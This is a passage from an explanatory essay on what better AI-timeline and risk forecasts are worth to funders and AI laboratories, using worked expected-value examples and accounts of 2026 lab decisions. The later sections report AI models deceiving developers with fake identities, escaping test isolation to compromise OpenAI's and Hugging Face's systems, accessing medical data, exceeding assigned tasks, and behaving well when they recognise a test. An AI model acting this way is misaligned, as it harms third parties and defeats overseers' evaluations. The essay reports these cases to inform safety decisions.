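A funder who is sure of the medium timeline raises its utility from 0.178 to 0.213, or 20%, if it learns that the short timeline is right and changes its spending schedule. A funder who is wrongly sure of the short timeline gains more from being corrected, with utility rising from 0.127 to 0.172, or 35%. Without the correction, it would spend money early that could have grown for another decade.

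Cook also tried a version in which a community builds up its skills and then uses them at full capacity. The same two corrections raise utility by 19% and 47%. The gains are largest when safety is hard and the funder is wrongly confident of a short timeline, and smallest when safety is easy, because almost any schedule then does well.

### What a small change in timelines is worth

Cook found that the funder gains little or nothing if its credence in the short timeline changes by less than ten percentage points. A funder who thinks the two timelines equally likely has a median forecast of 2030, and one who gives the short timeline 25% has a median forecast of 2033. In that range, a ten-point change in credence moves the median by about a year.

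The table helps to explain this result. A complete mistake lowers the funder's utility by 0.035 or 0.045, about 0.04 on average. The funder can adjust its spending by small amounts, so the loss should grow with the square of the mistake's size, as in Howard's game of guessing how a coin would land. A ten-point mistake then lowers utility by a hundredth as much, or 0.0004, which is about 0.2% of the funder's utility.

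Even so, 0.2% can be a lot of money. In Cook and Corlouer's original version, the funder starts with $4 billion. Another $400 million would raise its utility from 0.317 to 0.332, so each percentage point of success costs about $270 million. At that price, correcting a ten-point mistake is worth about $11 million and correcting a three-point mistake about $1 million. These figures are rough because the two versions use different inputs.

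If the funder could choose only between the two schedules in the table, it would switch to the fast one when its credence in the short timeline passed 56%. If it started at 50%, a forecast that moved its credence by five points would be worth nothing, because its choice wouldn't change. If it started at 56%, a forecast that moved its credence by three points would be worth about $32 million.

But the funder gets these gains only if it acts on the forecast. In 2022, funders were spending much more slowly than was best under either timeline, so they had reason to spend faster whichever one they believed. Switching from a steady 4% a year to the best schedule would have raised utility by 39% if the median AGI date was 2030 and by 15% if it was 2040. Correcting a badly wrong timeline could have gained them about as much.

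Several of the inputs are now out of date. The model assumes that the funder's capital grows by 20% a year, slowing to 8.5% over ten years. The paper names the FTX Foundation as a leading funder, and FTX collapsed a few weeks later. Under Cook's short timeline, AGI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2025. Funders also spend more now. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025.

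A reader also reported an apparent error in the model. The value of money spent just before AGI arrives seemed to depend on whether the inputs were in dollars or some other unit. Cook's percentages are therefore a poor guide for a funder today, although large mistakes about timelines probably still reduce the value of a funder's spending far more than small ones.

### Newer advice on when to give

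Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, offers a simpler model for a single donor. He put a large sum into a donor-advised fund, an account that can only pay out to charities. He expects his money to stop mattering after the "singularity", and wants to give the same amount every year until then. If it is five years away, he should give 20% of the fund a year, and if it is ten years away, 10%. If the two are equally likely, he should give 15% a year for five years and then, if the singularity has not happened, 5% a year for the next five.

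When Dickens replaces the two dates with a full distribution that has a median of seven years, he calculates that he should give about 20% in the first year and less in each later year. He recommends repeating the calculation before each donation.

A small forecasting edge makes almost no difference here. If a better forecast raises the probability of the five-year case from 50% to 53%, the first year's donation rises from 15% to 15.3% of the fund. For a donor with $10 million, that is an extra $30,000.

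The donor's expected investment return matters much more. Dickens assumes 5% a year after inflation. A commenter thought that funds specialising in AI companies could return 50–100% a year, but Dickens replied that shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Over five years, money grows by 28% at 5% a year and by 660% at 50% a year.

Models also differ on how fast a funder should spend. In an older one, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if AGI was coming soon. Cook and Corlouer recommended 25–35% a year if AGI comes early.

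In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should save most of their money for the time when AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that AI workers would make it much easier to expand organisations. But they acknowledge that new donors might crowd out the old ones, donors' values might drift while they wait, and charities might still need years of practical experience to grow well. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

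*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) recommends that a large donor give 30–50% of their budget before the end of 2029, rather than the figure of about 5% that it says MacAskill suggested in a draft. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. Someone who gives $1 billion today might provide half of that year's funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold first, the same donor might give $10 billion in a year when others give $1 trillion. Carol N adds that early grants help new organisations get started and help funders learn what works.

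Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers", arguing that by the time the money is spent, either humanity will have lost, or it will be winning and money will be plentiful. A commenter traced the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so improving them may matter more than preventing extinction. A more accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle which matters more.

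### How much should plans depend on the date?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should plan for the whole range of AI timelines, rather than for short or long ones. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a wide distribution at the time, which implied a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

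Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a better forecast raised that chance to 23%, the book would keep 77%. This could change his mind only if he had another project worth between 77% and 80% as much as a book that was sure to be in time. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than the next one, so this would be a rare coincidence.

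Timelines still matter. Ord guesses that in about half of cases, someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should switch to something faster. For a community of funders, he recommends a mix of projects that would produce results at different dates. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for it arriving late.

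One commenter agreed about the wide range but thought most people should still focus on short timelines, because the danger is greater if AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on it, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Work aimed at an early arrival also tends to stay useful if AI comes later, and the commenter thought work aimed at a late arrival was less likely to stay useful if AI came early. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

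The leader of PauseAI US thinks most timeline updates don't matter to someone with a strong plan, and worries more about people who overreact to them. Some have abandoned projects that might have been most useful around 2029, then spent months looking for something quicker and ended up with something worse. They acted as if work counted only if they finished it by the median date, although there is an even chance that AI arrives later. The PauseAI leader accepts that a good estimate can help with planning and with persuading others. A commenter replied that most people, including most of those who might take the most important actions, don't yet expect dramatic AI abilities within a decade. The commenter thought evidence-based forecasts had already drawn more people's attention to AGI and its risks, including some in governments.

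Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a timeline is from how much good a project can do if that timeline is right, which it calls leverage. It considers AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two of the researchers estimated how good the future would be in each case if AI doesn't take over, as a share of the best possible future. One gave 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The first researcher's estimates are about three to five times higher, but both rated the 2035 case best, 29% and 54% above the 2027 case. An early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian countries more influence.

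Forethought concludes that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover should focus on the next few years. Funders trying to prevent one should focus more on dates around 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Work to improve the future in scenarios where humanity keeps control has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away.

These estimates imply a probability threshold for choosing between grants. Suppose AI research will be automated in either 2027 or 2035, and a funder must choose between a grant that helps only in the first case and one that helps only in the second. Each would reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in its own case. If preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2035 case, the funder should choose the 2027 grant only if that date has at least a 57–60% chance. If the 2027 grant would instead reduce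 the risk by two points, the threshold falls to 39–43%. The funder's estimate of what each grant can achieve may therefore matter more than a few points of probability.

### Hundreds of grants, one timeline

A funder who makes hundreds of grants a year seems more like the bettor than like a laboratory making one large decision. The comparison holds for predictions about individual grants, such as whether a research team will finish its project. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving often state probabilities for the results of their grants to test and improve their judgement. Anyone who made 300 such predictions a year would take less than four years to make the 1,100 needed to show a three-point edge.

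Timelines are different because a single error affects every grant. Suppose the funder makes 300 grants of $1 million, and each has an even chance of losing $200,000 of its value because the forecast behind it is wrong. If every grant depended on a separate question, the funder would lose about $30 million in total, rarely more than $4 million above or below that. Since they all depend on the same timeline, the funder loses either nothing or $60 million.

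The average loss is $30 million in both cases, so making many grants doesn't protect the funder from bad luck with its timeline. But one forecast can improve 300 decisions, so the funder can afford to pay much more for it than someone making a single grant.

The funder can hedge by planning half its grants for each timeline, and it then loses $30 million whichever is right. It can also update its timeline every year, so an error need not affect later grants, though it can't recover money already spent.

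If the most widely read forecasts are wrong, many people, including funders, may make the same mistake at once. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute points out that the career advisers at 80,000 Hours use timeline forecasts in their advice, and that AI company leaders' forecasts inform their companies' policies.

### Has forecasting been worth the money?

Effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, according to an estimate by the former top-ranked Manifold player who wants them to stop. His total includes tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute and millions each for Metaculus, Manifold and several other organisations. He accepts that it was reasonable to try, because a few big successes could have made up for many failures. But he thinks a funder who gives on that basis has to stop when the successes don't come.

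He contrasts forecasting with other causes that effective altruists support, citing hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by preventing malaria, and laws on AI. He wants to see cases where a forecast demonstrably improved an important decision. He argues that if forecasts were very useful, funders would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to websites, tools and tournaments.

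The institute's head shares many of these concerns and says, for example, that the institute hasn't yet identified which experts people should trust on AI. But he thinks it is fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and organisations that publish data for everyone, whose benefits are also hard to measure. Governments and charities are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, and he thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small part of that on finding out whose expectations are accurate. He also expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

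There is little public evidence that the institute's work has changed decisions. The clearest example is still Coefficient Giving's request for better AI benchmarks. The International AI Safety Report and the press also cite the institute's work, but citations don't show that anyone made a different decision because of it. The institute's head says it has shown its confidential examples to its funders.

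One critic wrote that the defence has little in it apart from AI, so the institute should have to compete with other AI safety projects for money. Another doubted that informing AI companies' safety policies was a success, because those policies are weak, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened them further. The institute's head replied that this work has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts largely agree. The grant investigator at Founders Pledge thought it was too early to know whether the spending had been useful.

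The director of the Swift Centre instead complains that funders pay for research and neglect the people who might use it. He says that the team that trains the UK's 50,000 policy officials was interested in forecasting workshops, but that he couldn't find funding for them. He too stands to gain from such funding, because his organisation runs these workshops.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund. A commenter put the closed fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, or up to 1.6% of the money Coefficient Giving directed that year.

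The rule for the average value of a forecast gives a rough idea of what this money would have to achieve. If $1 billion were at stake in decisions with evenly spread thresholds, a forecast would be worth $500 million times the square of the shift in probability. To repay $15.9 million within the year, forecasting would have to move the probabilities behind those decisions by about 18 points. A three-point shift would be worth only $450,000.

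This calculation overstates the benefit in one way, because much of the money went to causes that have little to do with the forecasts. It understates the benefit in another, because the grants also paid for tools and research that other people can use for years. Still, a few large changes of mind would justify this level of spending much more easily than small gains in accuracy would.

### Finding questions that would change minds

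The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such questions systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events would change that probability a lot. They turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

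Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used their answers, along with those of colleagues standing in for worried experts, to choose 13 questions for closer study. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

The researchers use "value of information" to mean how much a person expects an answer to change their beliefs, whether or not it would change a decision. This differs from the value that Howard calculated for the company bidding for a contract. The scores give the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average, so a question that settled the matter would score 100%. A question about an event that would greatly change a person's beliefs about extinction but almost certainly won't happen gets a low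 score.

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths without an effective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or travel? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue will deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
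| Will researchers solve the problem of aligning superhuman AI? | Popular | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass a demanding Turing test by 2029? | Popular | 0.27% |
| Will machines match human intelligence? | Popular | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The popular question about machines matching human intelligence, the closest of the six to an AI timeline, would remove almost none of their uncertainty about extinction.

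The study was small, and one person's strong opinion could push a question up the ranking. The one-minute screening worked badly, since experts gave the second-highest score among the 2030 questions to one the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half. The method also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and fewer questions.

A question can change people's beliefs without having any value for their decisions. Among the 2030 questions, superforecasters and experts both gave the highest score to the one about AI cutting people off from money, voting or travel. If that happened, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction would rise from 0.25% to about 3%, and the experts' from 17% to about 32%. The event would persuade the superforecasters to buy the earlier safeguard, which is worth buying at any risk above 2%, but the experts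 would have bought it already.

### How to price a forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to support research that reduces "decision-relevant uncertainty". A funder can use five steps to check whether a forecast does this and work out what it is worth.

1. List the decisions that the forecast could affect.
2. Work out the threshold for each.
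3. Estimate how far the forecast is likely to move the probability, allowing for doubts about the forecaster.
4. Work out the stake, which is what the better choice gains if the event happens plus what the other choice gains if it doesn't.
5. Cross out any decision that has to be made before the forecast arrives.

For each remaining decision, the forecast is worth half the stake times how far it can move the probability past the threshold. The funder adds up these values.

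Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031. A research group offers a six-month study that is equally likely to raise or lower that probability by five points. The funder has four decisions to make.

The first decision is whether to spend $20 million on training new researchers or give it to existing teams. The training will be worth $30 million if AI arrives after 2031 and nothing if it arrives earlier, while the existing teams will produce $20 million of value either way. Training is therefore better by $10 million if AI arrives late, and the existing teams are better by $20 million if it arrives early, so the stake is the sum, $30 million. The threshold is a 33% chance of early arrival, above which the existing teams are the better choice.

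The second decision is whether to spend a reserve within two years or over ten. The third is a set of 100 small grants with evenly spread thresholds. The last, due next month, is whether to make a grant to a policy group.

| Decision | Stake | Threshold | Value of a 5-point study | Value of a 15-point study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train new researchers or fund existing teams | $30 million | 33% | $250,000 | $1,750,000 |
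| Spend the reserve quickly or slowly | $50 million | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| 100 small grants | $40 million in total | Evenly spread | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Policy grant, due next month | $10 million | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | | $300,000 | $2,200,000 |

The funder should therefore pay up to $300,000 for the five-point study. If the group charges $1 million, the funder should refuse unless others will share the cost. Ten funders in the same position could each pay $100,000 and all benefit, because they can all use the same forecast.

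How much the funder should pay depends heavily on how much it trusts the group. If the funder would move its probability by only half as much as the study suggests, the five-point study would move it by 2.5 points. The study could then no longer change the decision about training, and its total value would fall from $300,000 to $12,500. If the funder's board would also ignore the study half the time, that value would halve.

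A forecast's value also depends on how soon it arrives. The policy grant is exactly at its threshold, so a five-point forecast would be worth $250,000 for that decision if it arrived within a month. A quick preliminary estimate could be worth nearly as much as the full study.

The funder should also compare the study with other kinds of evidence. Suppose it isn't sure how well the training works, and thinks the training is equally likely to be worth $25 million or $35 million if AI arrives late. At the current 30% chance of early arrival, the funder would choose the training. If an evaluation of past trainees showed the lower figure, the funder would support existing teams instead, which would be worth $2.5 million more. The chance of that result is 50%, so the evaluation is worth $1.25 million, five times as much as the timeline study for the same decision.

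## What are better risk forecasts worth to an AI laboratory?

A laboratory can estimate the value of a risk forecast the same way a funder can, by listing its decisions and working out how close each one is to its threshold. The list is short, but most of the decisions recur with every new model.

| Decision | What the laboratory can undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | It can stop the run | The computing time, and anything the model did during training |
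| Let staff use the model | It can shut off access | Damage the model has already done |
| Use the model to help build its successors | It can stop using it | Improvements that later models already contain |
| Release the model on its own servers | It can withdraw the model | Misuse that has already happened |
| Publish the weights | Nothing | The copies other people have made |
| Delay a model | It can end the delay | The lead it lost to rivals |
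| Add a safeguard | It can loosen the safeguard | Sales it lost in the meantime |

A laboratory has to notice a problem before it can reverse a decision, even though most of these decisions look reversible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, with different protections at each stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, which helps only if a person or a monitoring program has spotted the problem.

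In the earlier launch example, with a gain of 100 or a loss of 300, the threshold was a 25% risk. If the laboratory could always withdraw a bad model and lose only 30, the threshold would rise to 77%, and the laboratory would launch whether the risk was 15% or 25%. Evidence about how quickly the laboratory would notice trouble would be more useful than a better estimate of the risk.

### How a safety framework sets a threshold

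Laboratories rarely publish a probability of disaster at which they would stop. Their safety frameworks instead name dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

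It is often unclear whether a model has crossed such a line, so a laboratory still has to estimate the probability that it has. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. It said that it had clearly ruled out the need for earlier models but could no longer do so for this one. Treating doubtful cases this way amounts to setting a low probability threshold for adding protections.

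Suppose the safeguards cost a laboratory $50 million in delay and lost sales, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model has crossed the line. The laboratory should then add them if it puts the probability of that above 5%. If it starts at 4%, evidence that would raise or lower its probability by three points is worth $10 million. If it starts at 15%, the same evidence is worth nothing, because the laboratory would add the safeguards at both 12% and 18%. If it starts at 50%, evidence is worth something only if it could lower the probability below 5%. A perfect test would save the laboratory $25 million on average, because half the time it would show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

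OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says the company first judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded that Astra did reach that level and so needed stronger safeguards than any earlier model. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for proof before adding them, the tests changed its decision. If it would have added them on the first judgement alone, the tests were useful only because they might have shown that the safeguards were unnecessary.

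Forecasts are more useful before a model exists, because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both wanted to anticipate a dangerous ability before a model had it. Anthropic's 2024 framework required a new assessment whenever a model's effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for one at every sixfold increase.

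Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to start building safeguards for its next model. Starting now wastes $10 million if the model turns out not to need them, and starting late costs $50 million in delay if it does. Starting now is therefore the better choice if the probability that the model will need them is above 10/60, or about 17%. If the laboratory's current estimate is 15%, a forecast that will move it to either 10% or 20% is worth $1 million on average. The laboratory cannot run a test instead, because the model does not exist yet.

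The frameworks leave much to judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and says the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as those industries are about their systems.

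The risk also depends on what the laboratory does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a single probability of catastrophe is of little use to a laboratory. The laboratory needs to know how much each safeguard or month of delay would lower that probability, as the mayor needed to know how well her barriers worked.

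### What moved the decisions of autumn 2026

OpenAI had planned to release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its own actions.

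Direct tests therefore changed the decision. OpenAI also had a fairly easy comparison to make, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. A new release would bring only the improvement over that model, while a failure could still do as much damage. If the improvement is worth 5 units and a failure loses 100, a release is worthwhile on average only when the risk of failure is below about 4.8%.

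If the laboratory starts with a risk estimate of 3%, a forecaster who moves it to 2% or 4% can't change the decision to release. But suppose a test has a 10% chance of an alarming result, which would raise the estimate to 15%. The laboratory would then hold back and avoid an expected loss of 10.75 units. A 10% chance of avoiding that loss makes the test worth about 1.1 units, more than half of the 1.85 units the laboratory expects to gain from releasing without the test.

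Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids an absolute estimate of the risk, which critics consider too unreliable to use, but it works badly if the predecessor is itself dangerous. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published on the day of OpenAI's announcement. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Some of these attacks used fake identities to deceive software developers.

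In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. By this account, Anthropic changed its threshold rather than its estimate of the risk, so a slightly better risk forecast would probably have made no difference.

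New evidence could still matter in January, because Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. The decision will depend on whether the work on security and alignment has succeeded, which the company can partly test.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. Over six weeks, 100 people do about 11 person-years of work.

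Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay gives the rest of the world only two to three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small because the company's other research continues. If the risk is 20% and safety work halves it every year, two and a half extra days would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point. Most of any benefit would have to come from what the reassigned staff achieve.

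Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland estimates the effect of keeping such a wait in place while AI takes over AI research:

| Measure | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

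The estimates for the longer wait come from wide distributions and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

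A laboratory could use these forecasts even if it doesn't trust anyone's date for advanced AI. An error in the date affects the estimates for both waiting periods, so the comparison between them may be more reliable than the date. The laboratory can also adjust the length of a wait, so even a small improvement in the forecast has some value. If the aim is to gain time, the 14-day wait is better than the six-week delay on Lifland's figures, provided Anthropic keeps the wait in place.

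Two other decisions also relied on direct tests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It can reverse both decisions once the safeguards improve.

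### Forecasts compared with tests

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and it has a test that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones fail. That chance rises to 67% if the model fails and drops to about 5% if it passes. The average squared change in the estimate is about 76 times the squared change from a forecaster who moves it by three percentage points.

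In the launch example, the test is worth 40 units, twice the 20 units the laboratory expects from launching without it. The forecaster's three points are worth nothing, because the estimate stays below the 25% threshold.

These figures assume that a dangerous model behaves as badly in the test as in use. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets that it said were real. Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well. Only 40% of dangerous models would then fail, a pass would lower the risk only to 14%, and the value of the test would drop from 40 units to 16. The test would still be far more useful than the forecaster, but a laboratory that didn't know about the problem would trust a pass too much.

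Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to measure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In the example, if an accident during testing would lose 300 units, a test worth 16 units is justified only if the chance of an accident is below about 5%.

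Asking forecasters carries no such danger, and they can answer before a laboratory has spent anything on training. Their forecasts suit early decisions, such as when to start building safeguards or how secure a data centre needs to be. A test suits the decision whether to release an existing model, though somebody still has to judge what the result means outside the test.

### Ten releases are not ten separate bets

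A laboratory that releases several models a year is a little like the bettor, but its errors don't cancel out as hers do. Jackson reports that OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the one it shelved. Models that share a base may share hidden flaws, and a laboratory that runs the same tests on all of them may miss the same flaw each time.

The laboratory can also be ruined, because after a catastrophic launch there are no later releases to make up for it.

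Successful releases provide some reassurance about the next one, but less if the next model is much more capable. A test that caught every problem in weaker models may miss problems in a model that can recognise the test.

As with the funder's timeline, though, one correction helps with many decisions. In the example, a test that dangerous models can't recognise is worth 24 units more per release than one they recognise half the time, or 240 units more over ten such releases.

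### Who gains from a forecast in a race

A forecast may be worth far less to a laboratory than to everyone else. Suppose the laboratory collects the whole gain of 100 from a good launch, but bears only 60 of the 300 lost in a bad one, through lawsuits and lost customers. It then expects to gain from launching at any risk below 62.5%, while society expects to gain only at risks below 25%.

The test that 80% of dangerous models fail is worth 40 units to society but only 1.6 to the laboratory. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time, its value falls to 16 units for society and to nothing for the laboratory, because a failure raises the risk only to 50%.

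Laboratories may also fail to fund a forecast or testing method that everyone can use. Suppose it would cost 5 units to develop and five laboratories would each gain 1.6 from it. Together they would gain 8, but none would pay for it alone. Each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, so governments and charities may have to fund the work.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* looks at AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives. A warning that a new model is dangerous could hurt a laboratory's business but be very valuable to the public. After OpenAI shelved its model, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's. Jackson thinks that Anthropic might want to exploit the delay and that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns.

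Rivals' reactions can make evidence less useful even to a laboratory that cares about everyone. Suppose a test raises the estimated risk of its launch to 30%, so that launching has an expected value of −20. If it holds back, a less careful rival may launch instead, with an expected value of −60. Holding back is then better only if the chance that the rival launches is below one in three. If the test instead raised the estimate to 67%, the laboratory should hold back even if the rival were certain to launch, because its own launch would have an expected value of about −167, which is worse than −60.

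However, the argument is convenient for any company that wants to go ahead. If two laboratories each believe the other is more reckless, both will launch, even if they have seen the same worrying evidence.

Amodei hopes for the opposite reaction, a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's good practices, partly because job candidates tell the employers they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. He accepts a tension in this, because it works best for the leading company and leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to better safety, and that a company could set a good example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could publish its risk findings and slow down without losing most of its influence.

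Laboratories may also withhold bad news. According to Jackson, OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, and the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Outside forecasters need to know about such incidents to estimate how often models misbehave.

Amodei proposes laws that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents. Independent evaluators would also get roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic already has evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture working inside the company.

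He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a defined process that avoids arbitrary judgement calls. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so weak. He would rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

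A government that counts the full loss of 300 would also gain more from modest evidence than the laboratory would. The ten-point test from the launch example would be worth 10 units to the government but nothing to a laboratory prepared to launch at 60%.
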